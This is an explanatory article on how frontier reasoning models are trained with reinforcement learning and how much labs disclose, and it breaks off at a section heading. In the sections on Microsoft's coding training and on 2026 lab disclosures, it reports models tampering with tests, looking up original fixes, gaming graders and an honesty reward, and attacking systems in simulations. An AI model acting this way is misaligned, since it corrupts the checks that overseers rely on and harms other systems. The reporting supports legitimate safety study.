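# What outsiders can infer about how frontier reasoning models are trained and scaled

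## How a reasoning model is made and which facts are withheld

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, a long stretch of intermediate working, before it answers a question or takes an action. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, popularised the term, and the other leading AI companies have since built their own reasoning models. Most of the strongest come from closed laboratories, which sell access to a model without publishing its weights (the numbers that define it) or the full recipe for training it. Outsiders who want to know how such a model was made, or what a much larger one could do, have to work from indirect evidence.

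The outline of the process is public, though. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model of that name, gives numbers for each stage and prints two attempts at a competition problem, one by a weak version of the model and one by a strong version. The problem runs as follows. Exactly three positive numbers k make the function

f(x) = (x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k) / x

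reach its minimum, over positive x, at exactly two points. Find the sum of the three. The answer is 240. Microsoft AI labels the problem as one from 2024, but it is number 15 in the second 2025 paper of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), as Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 15* confirms. Microsoft uses that year's AIME as a test and removes test problems from its reinforcement learning data, so the problem's part in the training stages below is hypothetical. The two attempts are real.

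### One problem, four stages

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, papers and news, then on another 3.55 trillion in phases that emphasized science, mathematics and code. The result is a base model. Given the AIME problem, a base model continues the text the way similar texts usually continue, perhaps with something that looks like a solution, perhaps with another exam question. It has learned a good deal of algebra, but pre-training does not reward it for arriving at 240.

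In fine-tuning, the developer pairs problems with worked solutions and trains the model, still by next-token prediction, to reproduce the solutions. The first solution on the Art of Problem Solving page could be one such solution. If the function touches its minimum value n at two points α and β, then f(x) − n must equal (x − α)²(x − β)² / x. Matching coefficients leaves four candidates for k: 8, 32, 200 and 512. A value of 512 would require one of the two points to be negative, which the problem forbids, and the other three add up to 240. A model trained on many such pairs learns to set out its work in steps.

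When another model writes those solutions, the procedure is called distillation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported in 2025 that Nvidia had trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on data from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and that Microsoft had trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. For its later MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used no outside model as a teacher. It began reinforcement learning without any example reasoning, collected about a million of the model's own successful solutions, fine-tuned the model on those, and then returned to reinforcement learning. The order of the stages therefore varies between developers, and outsiders cannot assume it.

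Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces imitation with trial and scoring. The model makes many complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts (up to 128 per problem in Microsoft's recipe), and a grader scores each one. For the AIME problem, the grader would extract the final number and compare it with 240. The weak version of the model guessed that the two minima sat at pairs of the visible roots 18, 72 and 98, which gave it the wrong values 40 and 152. It also kept 512 and answered 704, which would score zero. The strong version derived all four candidates, checked each against the condition that x be positive, rejected 512 and answered 240. The RL algorithm then makes the text of rollouts that score above their group's average more probable and the text of the others less probable.

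The model learns to check the sign of x without being taught to, because rollouts that include the check reach 240 more often. Over thousands of training steps, checking becomes more common. The weakness is that the reward depends only on the final number, so a lucky guess scores as high as a sound derivation. Even so, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives cheap automatic grading as one reason RL became central to reasoning models.

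In the Microsoft recipe, the developers train only on problems that the current model solves in 10% to 80% of its rollouts, because a group of rollouts that nearly all succeed or nearly all fail offers little to compare. This matters for reliability, since a problem that the model solves nine times in ten drops out of training even though the model still fails one attempt in ten. Training on harder problems may well fix some of those errors, but the recipe doesn't target them.

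The last stage happens after training, when someone gives the problem to the finished model. The computing used at this point is called inference compute, and the user or the company can choose how much to use. A longer chain of thought leaves room for the check on x. (Microsoft raised the limit on rollout length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 as its RL progressed.) More compute can also be used to sample many solutions and take the most common answer. Noam Brown, in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from OpenAI, cites a gain from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics test from majority voting with an earlier model called Minerva, with no further benefit well before 100 samples. Voting stops helping because it can only settle on the model's most frequent answer. In the AIME problem, it removes stray errors if that answer is 240, but if that answer is 704, taking more samples makes the vote more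 likely to return 704.

Brown also roughly traces how thinking time has grown, from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for current systems that run models inside supporting software. He concludes that evaluators should plot scores against compute or time. A success rate reported without its inference budget is hard to interpret or compare with other results.

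### Training compute and its logarithmic axis

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb, which Epoch AI uses, is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, but only about 35 billion are active for each token, so its main pre-training phase, on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, took about 6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating text takes less compute, roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because there is no learning step. An answer of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, around a billionth of the pre-training compute.

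Charts of training compute almost always have a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width, partly because the numbers vary so much. In 2025 Epoch AI put the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning at under 10²⁰ FLOP, that of DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10²³, and the largest complete training runs of the time at more than 10²⁶. On a linear axis from zero to 10²⁶, Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage would be less than a millionth of the way along.

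The other reason is that, over the ranges developers have published, scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time compute multiplies by the same factor. This makes a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, but each step along it takes more additional compute than the last. If a tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, then going from 60% to 80% takes a hundred times the compute.

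### Succeeding once, ever, or always

Suppose a model solves a particular task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then p determines three different success rates.

| Measure | What it gives the chance of | Formula | p = 0.9, k = 8 | p = 0.99, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one attempt succeeding | p | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| pass@k | at least one of k attempts succeeding | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 0.99999999 | above 0.99999999 |
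| pass^k | all k attempts succeeding | p^k | 0.43 | 0.92 |

With p = 0.9, the same model on the same task is almost certain to succeed if the job needs one success in eight attempts, but more likely than not to fail if it needs eight in a row. Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the good attempt, as a test suite can for code. Pass^k fits jobs where every attempt counts, such as an agent issuing refunds all day with nobody checking the results. For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, p has to be about 0.987, so the failure rate has to fall from one in 10 to about one in 76.

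High reliability here means success in at least 99% of repeated attempts on a stated class of tasks. Even at 99%, the chance of a hundred attempts without a failure is only about 37%. Still, going from 90% to 99% means removing nine of every ten failures, though the score rises by only nine points. Published scores are usually averages over tasks of unequal difficulty, so raising Microsoft's 97.0% on AIME 2025 to the eighth power would not reliably give the chance of solving a problem eight times in a row.

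### What outsiders would want to know

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of what companies disclose. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of the drop occurred because the 2025 edition replaced many indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The index covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3, all of which have newer successors, so it is evidence about the companies' habits in 2025 and only indirectly about their current models.

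Six missing facts matter most for judging how a reasoning model was trained and scaled.

- The size of the base model. OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero on model information, a category that includes size. Without a parameter count, the 6-FLOP rule lacks one of its two inputs.
- The amount of RL compute. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run at all. OpenAI did indicate that o3 took ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI reads as RL compute, but a ratio between two unknown amounts doesn't fix either of them.
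- The tasks and their graders. Microsoft describes a set of more than five million science and mathematics samples, and 160,000 programming problems with tests. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero on the properties of their training data, such as its size and its mix of subjects.
- The share of distilled data. Seven of the 13 companies named the models from which their own derived, and a name still leaves the proportion open. Distillation also spoils a tempting inference: Phi-4-reasoning scored well after an RL stage that cost less than 0.01% of its pre-training, so a good score is no proof of a large RL effort.
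- The number of failed runs and experiments. IBM put the cost of its Granite model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run took $2 million. At Writer, as Wan and colleagues read its figures, the final run took about 80%. Knowing the cost of a final run therefore says little about the cost of getting there.
- The internal success curves. A laboratory can test each saved version of a model at several inference budgets, as many times as it likes, and see how often a task that usually succeeds fails. Outsiders get the points and plots that the company selects. They cannot fully trust those either, since no company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

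Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold information about inputs because they fear copyright lawsuits over their data and may regard their computing as a competitive advantage. Disclosure is still possible, since IBM earned every available point on the resources that went into its model. But IBM's models are small, and the index shows that companies disclosed the least about compute for the models that probably used the most of it. Technical reports have also become less dependable. Meta published none for Llama 4, and Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

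### Three questions and the evidence for them

Outsiders have to infer what the training method is, how much the companies have scaled it, and whether further scaling would make the models highly reliable. The last is the hardest to infer, because even someone who knew the exact method and amount of compute would still need to know how success rates above 90% change with further scaling, and companies seldom publish the measurements that would show this.

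Outsiders have several kinds of evidence. Technical reports from developers such as Microsoft and DeepSeek describe whole training recipes, though the closed laboratories may use different ones. Official statements from the closed laboratories confirm isolated facts, and their products show traces of the training, for instance in the fragments of reasoning that users get to see. Companies' financial accounts and hardware counts put an upper bound on the compute a training run can have used. Small-scale experiments measure how the gains from RL grow with compute, at sizes that outsiders can afford. Laboratories' published training curves relate success to compute for a few large models, sometimes without units on the axis. Prices give hints about a model's size and the cost of a correct answer. Repeated tests of the finished models come closest to measuring reliability.

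## Training recipes in detailed technical reports

Few developers publish enough detail for an outsider to follow their training setting by setting. Microsoft AI did so for MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. Much of its account of the RL stage concerns stability. This was the company's first in-house reasoning model, and it had no example reasoning to start from, so the RL run had to stay stable for thousands of steps.

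### How one update works

An update begins with the model making 16 trial attempts at a problem. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% succeed, the training software drops the problem. Otherwise the model makes the full group of 128 new attempts, and the software keeps the problem only if 10% to 80% of those succeed. The trial attempts save compute by screening out problems that the second filter would probably reject.

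Every attempt in the group then receives a reward, which Microsoft AI builds from three parts:

R = R_task + 0.5 × R_language − 0.25 × R_length

For a mathematics problem, R_task would typically be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_language starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for every non-English word in the chain of thought. Microsoft added it because the model began to mix languages as its outputs grew longer, which coincided with unstable training. R_length is the attempt's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the model's success rate on that problem. An attempt that uses half the maximum therefore loses 0.1 points on a problem with an 80% success rate, but only 0.0125 on one with a 10% success rate. The penalty discourages repetition and hedging on easy problems but barely reduces the reward for long reasoning on hard ones.

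The next step compares the attempts with each other. Microsoft uses a modified version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

Here mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts are correct and we ignore the language and length terms, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on that model, GRPO was designed to be simpler and use fewer resources than the earlier standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. That algorithm normally needs a second network to predict how well an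 attempt will go, and GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the algorithm assigns credit imprecisely. In a correct attempt of 50,000 tokens, it makes a useless detour more probable along with the decisive step. This works on average because useless detours also appear in failed attempts, where the algorithm makes them less probable.

The software then adjusts the model, within limits on how far one batch can push it. For each token, it computes a ratio r, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the attempt. A token stops contributing to the update once r rises above an upper bound in a successful attempt or falls below a lower bound in a failed one. Microsoft AI sets the lower bound at 0.4 and lets the upper bound vary between 2.5 and 5. If the old version gave a token a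 2% chance, one batch can raise that to about 5% when the upper bound is 2.5 and about 10% when it is 5.

Microsoft adjusts the upper bound to control entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If entropy is too low, the attempts are nearly identical and there is little to compare within the group, while too much entropy makes the text incoherent. After each step, the software raises the upper bound by 0.25 if entropy is below the target of 0.3 and lowers it by 0.25 if entropy is above. Microsoft found that this worked better than the more obvious approach of adding an entropy bonus to the objective.

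Standard GRPO also sets no limit on updates in some cases, such as for tokens from a failed attempt that the updated model has become more likely to produce. The reasoning was that the model should be free to correct itself. Microsoft found that these cases occasionally produced enormous updates, so its software ignores any token whose ratio exceeds 50.

### Keeping a long run alive

Microsoft raised the limit on output length in stages, doubling it each time. Early on, the model seldom needs long chains of thought, so a low limit reduces the number of tokens generated. In the last stage, when the limit reached 128,000 tokens, Microsoft also removed the length penalty.

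Most of the computing in RL goes into generating attempts. In the largest job that Microsoft AI describes, 4,096 of 4,864 chips generated attempts and 768 updated the model. The generating chips always run a slightly old copy of the model, because they receive new weights only after every five updates, and the software discards attempts from a copy more than eight refreshes behind. They also run different software from the training chips, so the two sides assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These discrepancies compound over a long attempt. Early in the system's development, they sometimes grew until performance collapsed.

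Restoring a saved version from before the collapse often didn't help, because the instability had entered the model's weights many steps earlier. Microsoft instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the old model's successful attempts (self-distillation), then resumed RL. About a million attempts were enough for the fresh copy to match the old model. Using far more gave diminishing returns and risked narrowing the model's range of solutions, leaving less for RL to explore.

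Microsoft found that self-distillation worked better with attempts from several late versions of the model than with attempts from the final version alone, perhaps because the mix was more varied. For a fixed number of tokens, covering more problems helped more than including more solutions to each. Including attempts with wrong final answers made little difference, which suggests that the fresh copy learns the way of working as much as the answers. Microsoft still used only successful attempts, because it had plenty of them.

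Self-distillation also let Microsoft carry progress over to a better base model when one became available. Switching base models this way makes the training curve harder to interpret.

### Three specialists, one model

Microsoft ran this process three times in parallel from the same base model to make three specialists: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

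For the software specialist, Microsoft AI started from 102 million changes that programmers had proposed to public code on GitHub. About 4.87 million were suitable and had a linked description of the problem, and 265,617 of these became working exercises, each with the project's code, a task and hidden tests. The model is rewarded if tests that failed before its change now pass and nothing else breaks. It still found ways to cheat. It searched the internet for the original fix, looked for it in the project's stored history, and tampered with the tests. In response, Microsoft AI cut off or restricted network access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. It still uses language models to watch for new ways of cheating.

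To merge the specialists, Microsoft fine-tuned a single model on their successful attempts. Science, mathematics and coding made up 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because their chains of thought are long. Microsoft then ran a light final round of RL targeting safety, unnecessary refusals and style. It kept some science and coding problems in this round because the model's reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse without them.

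### What the curves show, and the missing compute figure

Microsoft AI plots three main curves of pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, against training steps. Two follow the science specialist, on AIME 2025 and on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming problems. The third follows the software specialist on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in public code. Microsoft calls the improvement log-linear, meaning roughly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the AIME chart as an upward trend with fluctuations, on values from 0.2 to 1.0. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 87.7% on LiveCodeBench and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

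These curves are good evidence that the recipe can keep improving a model for a long time. They are weaker evidence of how much a given amount of extra RL helps, because other things also changed during training. A more detailed version of the science curves marks each restart by self-distillation, each change of base model and each increase in the output limit. A point far to the right therefore reflects more RL, a better starting model and a higher output limit, and nobody outside Microsoft can separate the effects of the three.

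The horizontal axis shows steps, and a late step takes much more compute than an early one because attempts can be up to sixteen times as long. To convert steps into compute, an outsider would need to know how many chips ran and for how long. Microsoft AI's account of the RL stage gives the number of chips in the largest job, but not how long that job ran or the total compute used.

Pre-training compute can be estimated from the reported figures. *mai 1*, a page of an outsider's notes on Microsoft's models, uses the reported 51 hours of overhead and 90% productive time to infer a run of about 510 hours, or 3.76 million chip-hours of productive work on 8,192 chips. The largest RL job, on 4,864 chips, would take about 32 days to use as many chip-hours, though the comparison is rough because it ran on a newer chip. RL would be a modest addition to pre-training if that job ran for one week, but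 the larger part of the total if it ran for three months. Even the most detailed of these reports doesn't say how long the job ran, so RL's share of compute remains unknown.

### Why the signal fades near 100%

If every attempt in a group succeeds, the advantage formula provides no signal for making the model more reliable, because the task rewards are all equal and each reward minus the mean is zero. A length penalty would still separate the attempts, but only by favouring the short ones. Groups in which every attempt fails also provide no such signal, but they matter less here because they grow rarer as the model becomes more reliable.

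The chance that a group contains at least one failure is one minus pass^k, or 1 − p^k for independent attempts. The table gives this chance for groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, and of 128, the size Microsoft used. The last column gives the chance that a problem gets through Microsoft's trial batch, which requires at least four failures in 16. All the figures are calculated from the published settings; neither company reports them.

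| Success rate p | Group of 16 contains a failure | Group of 128 contains a failure | Problem passes Microsoft's trial batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | over 99.99% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 72% | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.999 | 1.6% | 12% | about 2 in a billion |

With groups of 16, a developer has to generate about 20 attempts for each group that contains a failure when p is 0.9, about 108 when p is 0.99, and about 1,000 when p is 0.999. The number of attempts needed rises roughly in proportion as failures become rarer. Microsoft's filter removes such problems long before failures become that rare, which makes sense for a developer who wants the largest gain per chip-hour. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 public studies and reports, notes that DAPO, a published variant of GRPO, also filters, dropping every group in which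 all attempts succeed or all fail.

A rare failure strongly affects training. In a group of 16 with a single failure, the failed attempt has an advantage of −3.87 and each successful one +0.26. But the failure may be the grader's mistake. Li and colleagues point out that rule-based graders sometimes reject an answer that is equivalent to the correct one. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. If a model is right half the time, only about 1% of its recorded failures are false. If it is right 99% of the time, about half are false, and training would push it away from correct answers about as often as from wrong ones. Microsoft screens for wrong answer keys. When its strongest solver mostly disagrees with a key, a judge compares the two answers without knowing which is which. This catches keys that are plainly wrong, but probably not occasional grading errors on problems the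 model nearly always solves.

RL may still be able to reach 99%. Developers can supply harder tasks, on which the model fails often enough to learn, and hope that the improvement carries over to easier ones. MAI-Thinking-1 is some evidence that it does. Microsoft AI filtered out problems that the model already solved dependably and did not include AIME 2025 in the training set, yet the model averages 97% on that test. Learning from problems at the edge of its ability made it more dependable on easier ones. But the carry-over is uneven. Microsoft AI found that training on science problems helped the software specialist with its multi-step work, while training on software tasks did not help with single-answer science problems.

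This reply is stronger for long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, and any slip spoils the job. The job then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), which is within the range Microsoft's filter keeps. So a failure that is too rare to train on in isolation becomes common enough when the developer strings many steps together. The drawback is that the reward no longer identifies the faulty step. In Microsoft's software training, the advantage applies equally to every token of every step, so when one step spoils a job, the 49 good steps are penalized as much as the bad one. The model would need many such jobs to average this out. Real agents can also often notice and repair a slip, so the 60% figure is only a rough guide.

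Developers can also use other training signals. For some of its tool-use exercises, Microsoft has a language model split the task into parts and grade each separately, which gives partial credit. Fine-tuning on saved solutions doesn't require failed attempts. Distillation can supply a target for every token, even in successful attempts, although it does little to make the student more reliable than its teacher. The public recipes don't show whether any of these signals is enough to get from 97% to 99.9% reliability, because their developers chose tasks and filters for other purposes.

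### How other open recipes compare

DeepSeek published two versions of its recipe in 2025. In the simpler one, R1-Zero, it applied GRPO directly to a base model without any examples of reasoning, as Microsoft later did. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, checked by rule, and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so the model made about 5.3 million attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over its answers. Both the score and the length of the answers jumped when DeepSeek doubled the output limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, so these results have the same confound as Microsoft's curves.

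R1-Zero wrote poorly and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It then ran RL, fine-tuned the model again on selected solutions and general writing, and finished with another 1,700 steps of RL. It added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered performance. It limited reward models that imitate human preferences to the last 400 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them with longer exposure.

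Two working recipes can differ widely in how they limit the ratio r. Microsoft's upper bound never exceeds 5. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set its clipping parameter to 10, which puts the upper bound at 11. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low value cuts off learning for many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable. Microsoft reports the same trade-off and uses a controller to manage it.

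DeepSeek has since moved closer to Microsoft's arrangement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following, using fine-tuning and then GRPO. DeepSeek merges the experts through on-policy distillation, in which the combined model generates text and is trained to bring its probabilities for that text closer to the experts' probabilities. Microsoft's combined model instead learns from text that its specialists generated earlier. The difference could matter for reliability, because training a model on its own text corrects its own mistakes, which may never appear in the good solutions it would otherwise copy.

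| | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | no example reasoning | a few thousand examples (none for R1-Zero) | fine-tuning in each domain |
| RL algorithm | GRPO with entropy control and an extra limit | GRPO | GRPO |
| Organisation | three specialists | one model, two rounds of RL | one expert per domain |
| Merging | fine-tuning on the specialists' solutions, then light RL | none | on-policy distillation |

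Other developers share this common core. Li and colleagues find that fine-tuning on long chains of thought, distillation, RL with checkable rewards and GRPO-style algorithms recur across the reports on R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Magistral, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron. *Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), an unsigned commentary, reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5 also uses GRPO and has a method for keeping earlier reasoning available across conversation turns. The commentary is a weak source; for example, it attributes Microsoft's early collapses to a difference in numerical precision, whereas Microsoft attributes them to differences in software and in how the two sides split up the work.

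The agreement on GRPO may also be less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues warn that knowing which algorithm a developer used does not isolate the cause of a gain, because two recipes with the same algorithm can differ in their problems, graders, teachers and base models. They cite recent work suggesting that these differences often matter more than the algorithm. They also discuss evidence that this kind of RL may largely increase the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce occasionally. If so, RL mainly makes a model more reliable on tasks within its reach and is less promising for tasks beyond it.

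The reports give outsiders little basis for comparing the share of compute that goes to RL. For R1, outsiders have DeepSeek's total training cost and Epoch AI's estimate of the RL stage. For MAI-Thinking-1, they have only indirect evidence. Its groups are eight times as large as R1-Zero's and its final output limit is twice as long, which suggests that it used more compute for RL, but outsiders can't calculate how much without knowing the length of the run.

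### The early guesses about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview without publishing its training recipe, so outsiders had to guess how it worked. Two popular guesses came from earlier research. One was that o1 used tree search, exploring many branches of a solution and discarding bad ones, as game-playing programs do with moves. The other was that OpenAI had trained a process reward model, a separate network that grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Both were reasonable, because feedback on the final answer alone seemed to provide too little information to teach a long chain of reasoning.

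A few months after o1's release, R1-Zero showed that final answers can provide enough signal to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek's recipe generates complete attempts and compares their final answers, with no branching search during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they graded steps or final answers, because models had learned to exploit them in large-scale RL and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the process. The model still learned to go back over its work and try alternatives. This amounts to a kind of search within a single chain of thought, and similar behaviour in o1 may be why outsiders suspected that it relied on a search algorithm.

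This result shows that a reasoning model does not need tree search or step-by-step grading, but not whether OpenAI used either of them. Research into grading steps continued. Li and colleagues describe several later methods, though researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether these add anything to grading the outcome. These methods are of particular interest for reliability because a step grader could in principle find a flaw in an attempt whose final answer is correct.

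### From an open recipe to a closed laboratory

Microsoft and DeepSeek have each shown that their own recipe is sufficient to reach a certain level of performance. A closed laboratory could be using the same recipe with more compute, a variant with better graders, or something quite different. Several developers arrived at similar methods, which makes the first two possibilities more likely, but developers borrow from one another's publications. Microsoft took its starting algorithm and first prompt template from DeepSeek's work, so the two are not independent confirmations.

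Microsoft AI says that MAI-Thinking-1 does not lead the field. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 84.2%, against the 92.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, it scored 46.0% against GPT-5.4's 75.1%, though Microsoft had not trained it specifically for that setting. A larger base model, more or better tasks, more RL or a different method could each explain the gap, and outsiders cannot tell from the open recipe which of them does.

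Outsiders can apply the arithmetic of group comparison to other laboratories more safely than they can apply the recipe, because the arithmetic depends only on the form of the training signal. If a laboratory trains only on differences in outcome between attempts at the same task, it will find fewer of those differences as its model approaches 100% on that task. To apply this to a particular closed laboratory, outsiders still need to know that it relies on such a signal, and how hard, long and well graded its tasks are.

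## What closed laboratories say and what their products reveal

The leading closed laboratories all confirm that they train their reasoning models with reinforcement learning, but they say little about how much of it they do or on which tasks. Most of what they disclose is in system cards (Google and xAI call theirs model cards), which companies publish with new models mainly to report safety tests. The section on training is usually a few paragraphs long.

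The cards from the second half of 2025 are typical. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, and adds that the models learned to reason through RL. Anthropic lists similar sources for Claude Opus 4.5, plus synthetic data it generated itself. For Grok 4, xAI names the kinds of reward it used: human feedback, answers that software can verify, and grading by other models. Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on each token, and that it isn't a modification of an earlier model. The second statement is unusually useful because it rules out a reused base model, a possibility that OpenAI's card leaves open. None of the four cards gives a parameter count, a number of training tokens or an amount of RL compute.

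All four models have successors, but the cards still serve the same purpose. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised that the card for its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would give more detail on safety, security and alignment testing. At the launch two days later, OpenAI gave one number about training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. As with Microsoft's largest RL job, outsiders can't calculate the compute from the chip count without knowing how long the run lasted.

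### How much RL, in the companies' own words

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to produce huge gains, and that companies were working fast to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. His figures imply that the cheap phase would be short. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, three increases would raise spending from $1 million to $1 billion, and three more would raise it to $1 trillion.

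Companies have since confirmed the direction but seldom the amounts. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run RL at pre-training scale. This probably means the two stages used comparable amounts of compute, but xAI gave neither figure. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think Google used less than 5% as much compute for post-training (everything after pre-training, including RL) as for pre-training on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They say Google increased the amount for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other laboratories. They don't explain how they arrived at this. If they and xAI are both right, two competitive models from the same year differed about twentyfold in RL compute relative to pre-training.

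### Training facts in the safety disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. When they explained what they had changed since, both companies described parts of their training that their system cards rarely cover.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was still holding back what it called its largest planned frontier RL run, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. So OpenAI runs RL as several jobs of different sizes, and some are not aimed directly at a product. OpenAI did not say whether the largest of these uses more compute than pre-training.

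OpenAI was already assessing Astra on 7 August, when it decided that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It later reported restarting the large RL run on 28 August, and it described the larger runs it had held back as being for future versions of Astra. The first version came out on 3 September, so it almost certainly owes little or nothing to the restarted run, and its test results don't show what OpenAI's largest RL effort can achieve. Released models may also lag behind those OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company had withdrawn from its own staff for a time after new kinds of failure.

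OpenAI also said that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Since generating attempts takes most of the compute in RL, monitoring them could add substantially to the total. An outsider who counts chips and assumes they all generate attempts or update the model would overestimate the amount of training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's graders as language models that read transcripts of the model's attempts and produce scores, which feed into the reward. OpenAI does not want the graders to score the chain of thought, because the model could learn to write misleading reasoning, but they accidentally did so in some of its RL training. Anthropic reported a similar accident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*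 (2026). At least some of OpenAI's rewards therefore depend on a model's judgement, where errors are harder to rule out than in a comparison with a known answer.

Anthropic's post has the most detail on tasks. An RL environment is a task together with the software the model acts in and the rule that scores it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, faulty configurations and rewards the model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic was buying environments from more than a dozen outside companies, which would fit with its difficulty keeping up with checks, but they name no source for the number.

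A tenth of environments may not account for a tenth of training. A task that no attempt passes has little effect. The damage comes from tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, because every success rewards the wrong behaviour. To measure this effect, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that its models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model pursued high scores so strongly that it attacked other systems in simulations to get them.

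In February 2026, during a training run, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and piling up caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of RL, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier saved version. Like Microsoft, it watches a long run and intervenes by hand, so a finished model doesn't reflect one fixed recipe. Anthropic didn't publish the length of the whole run.

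### What law and audits extract

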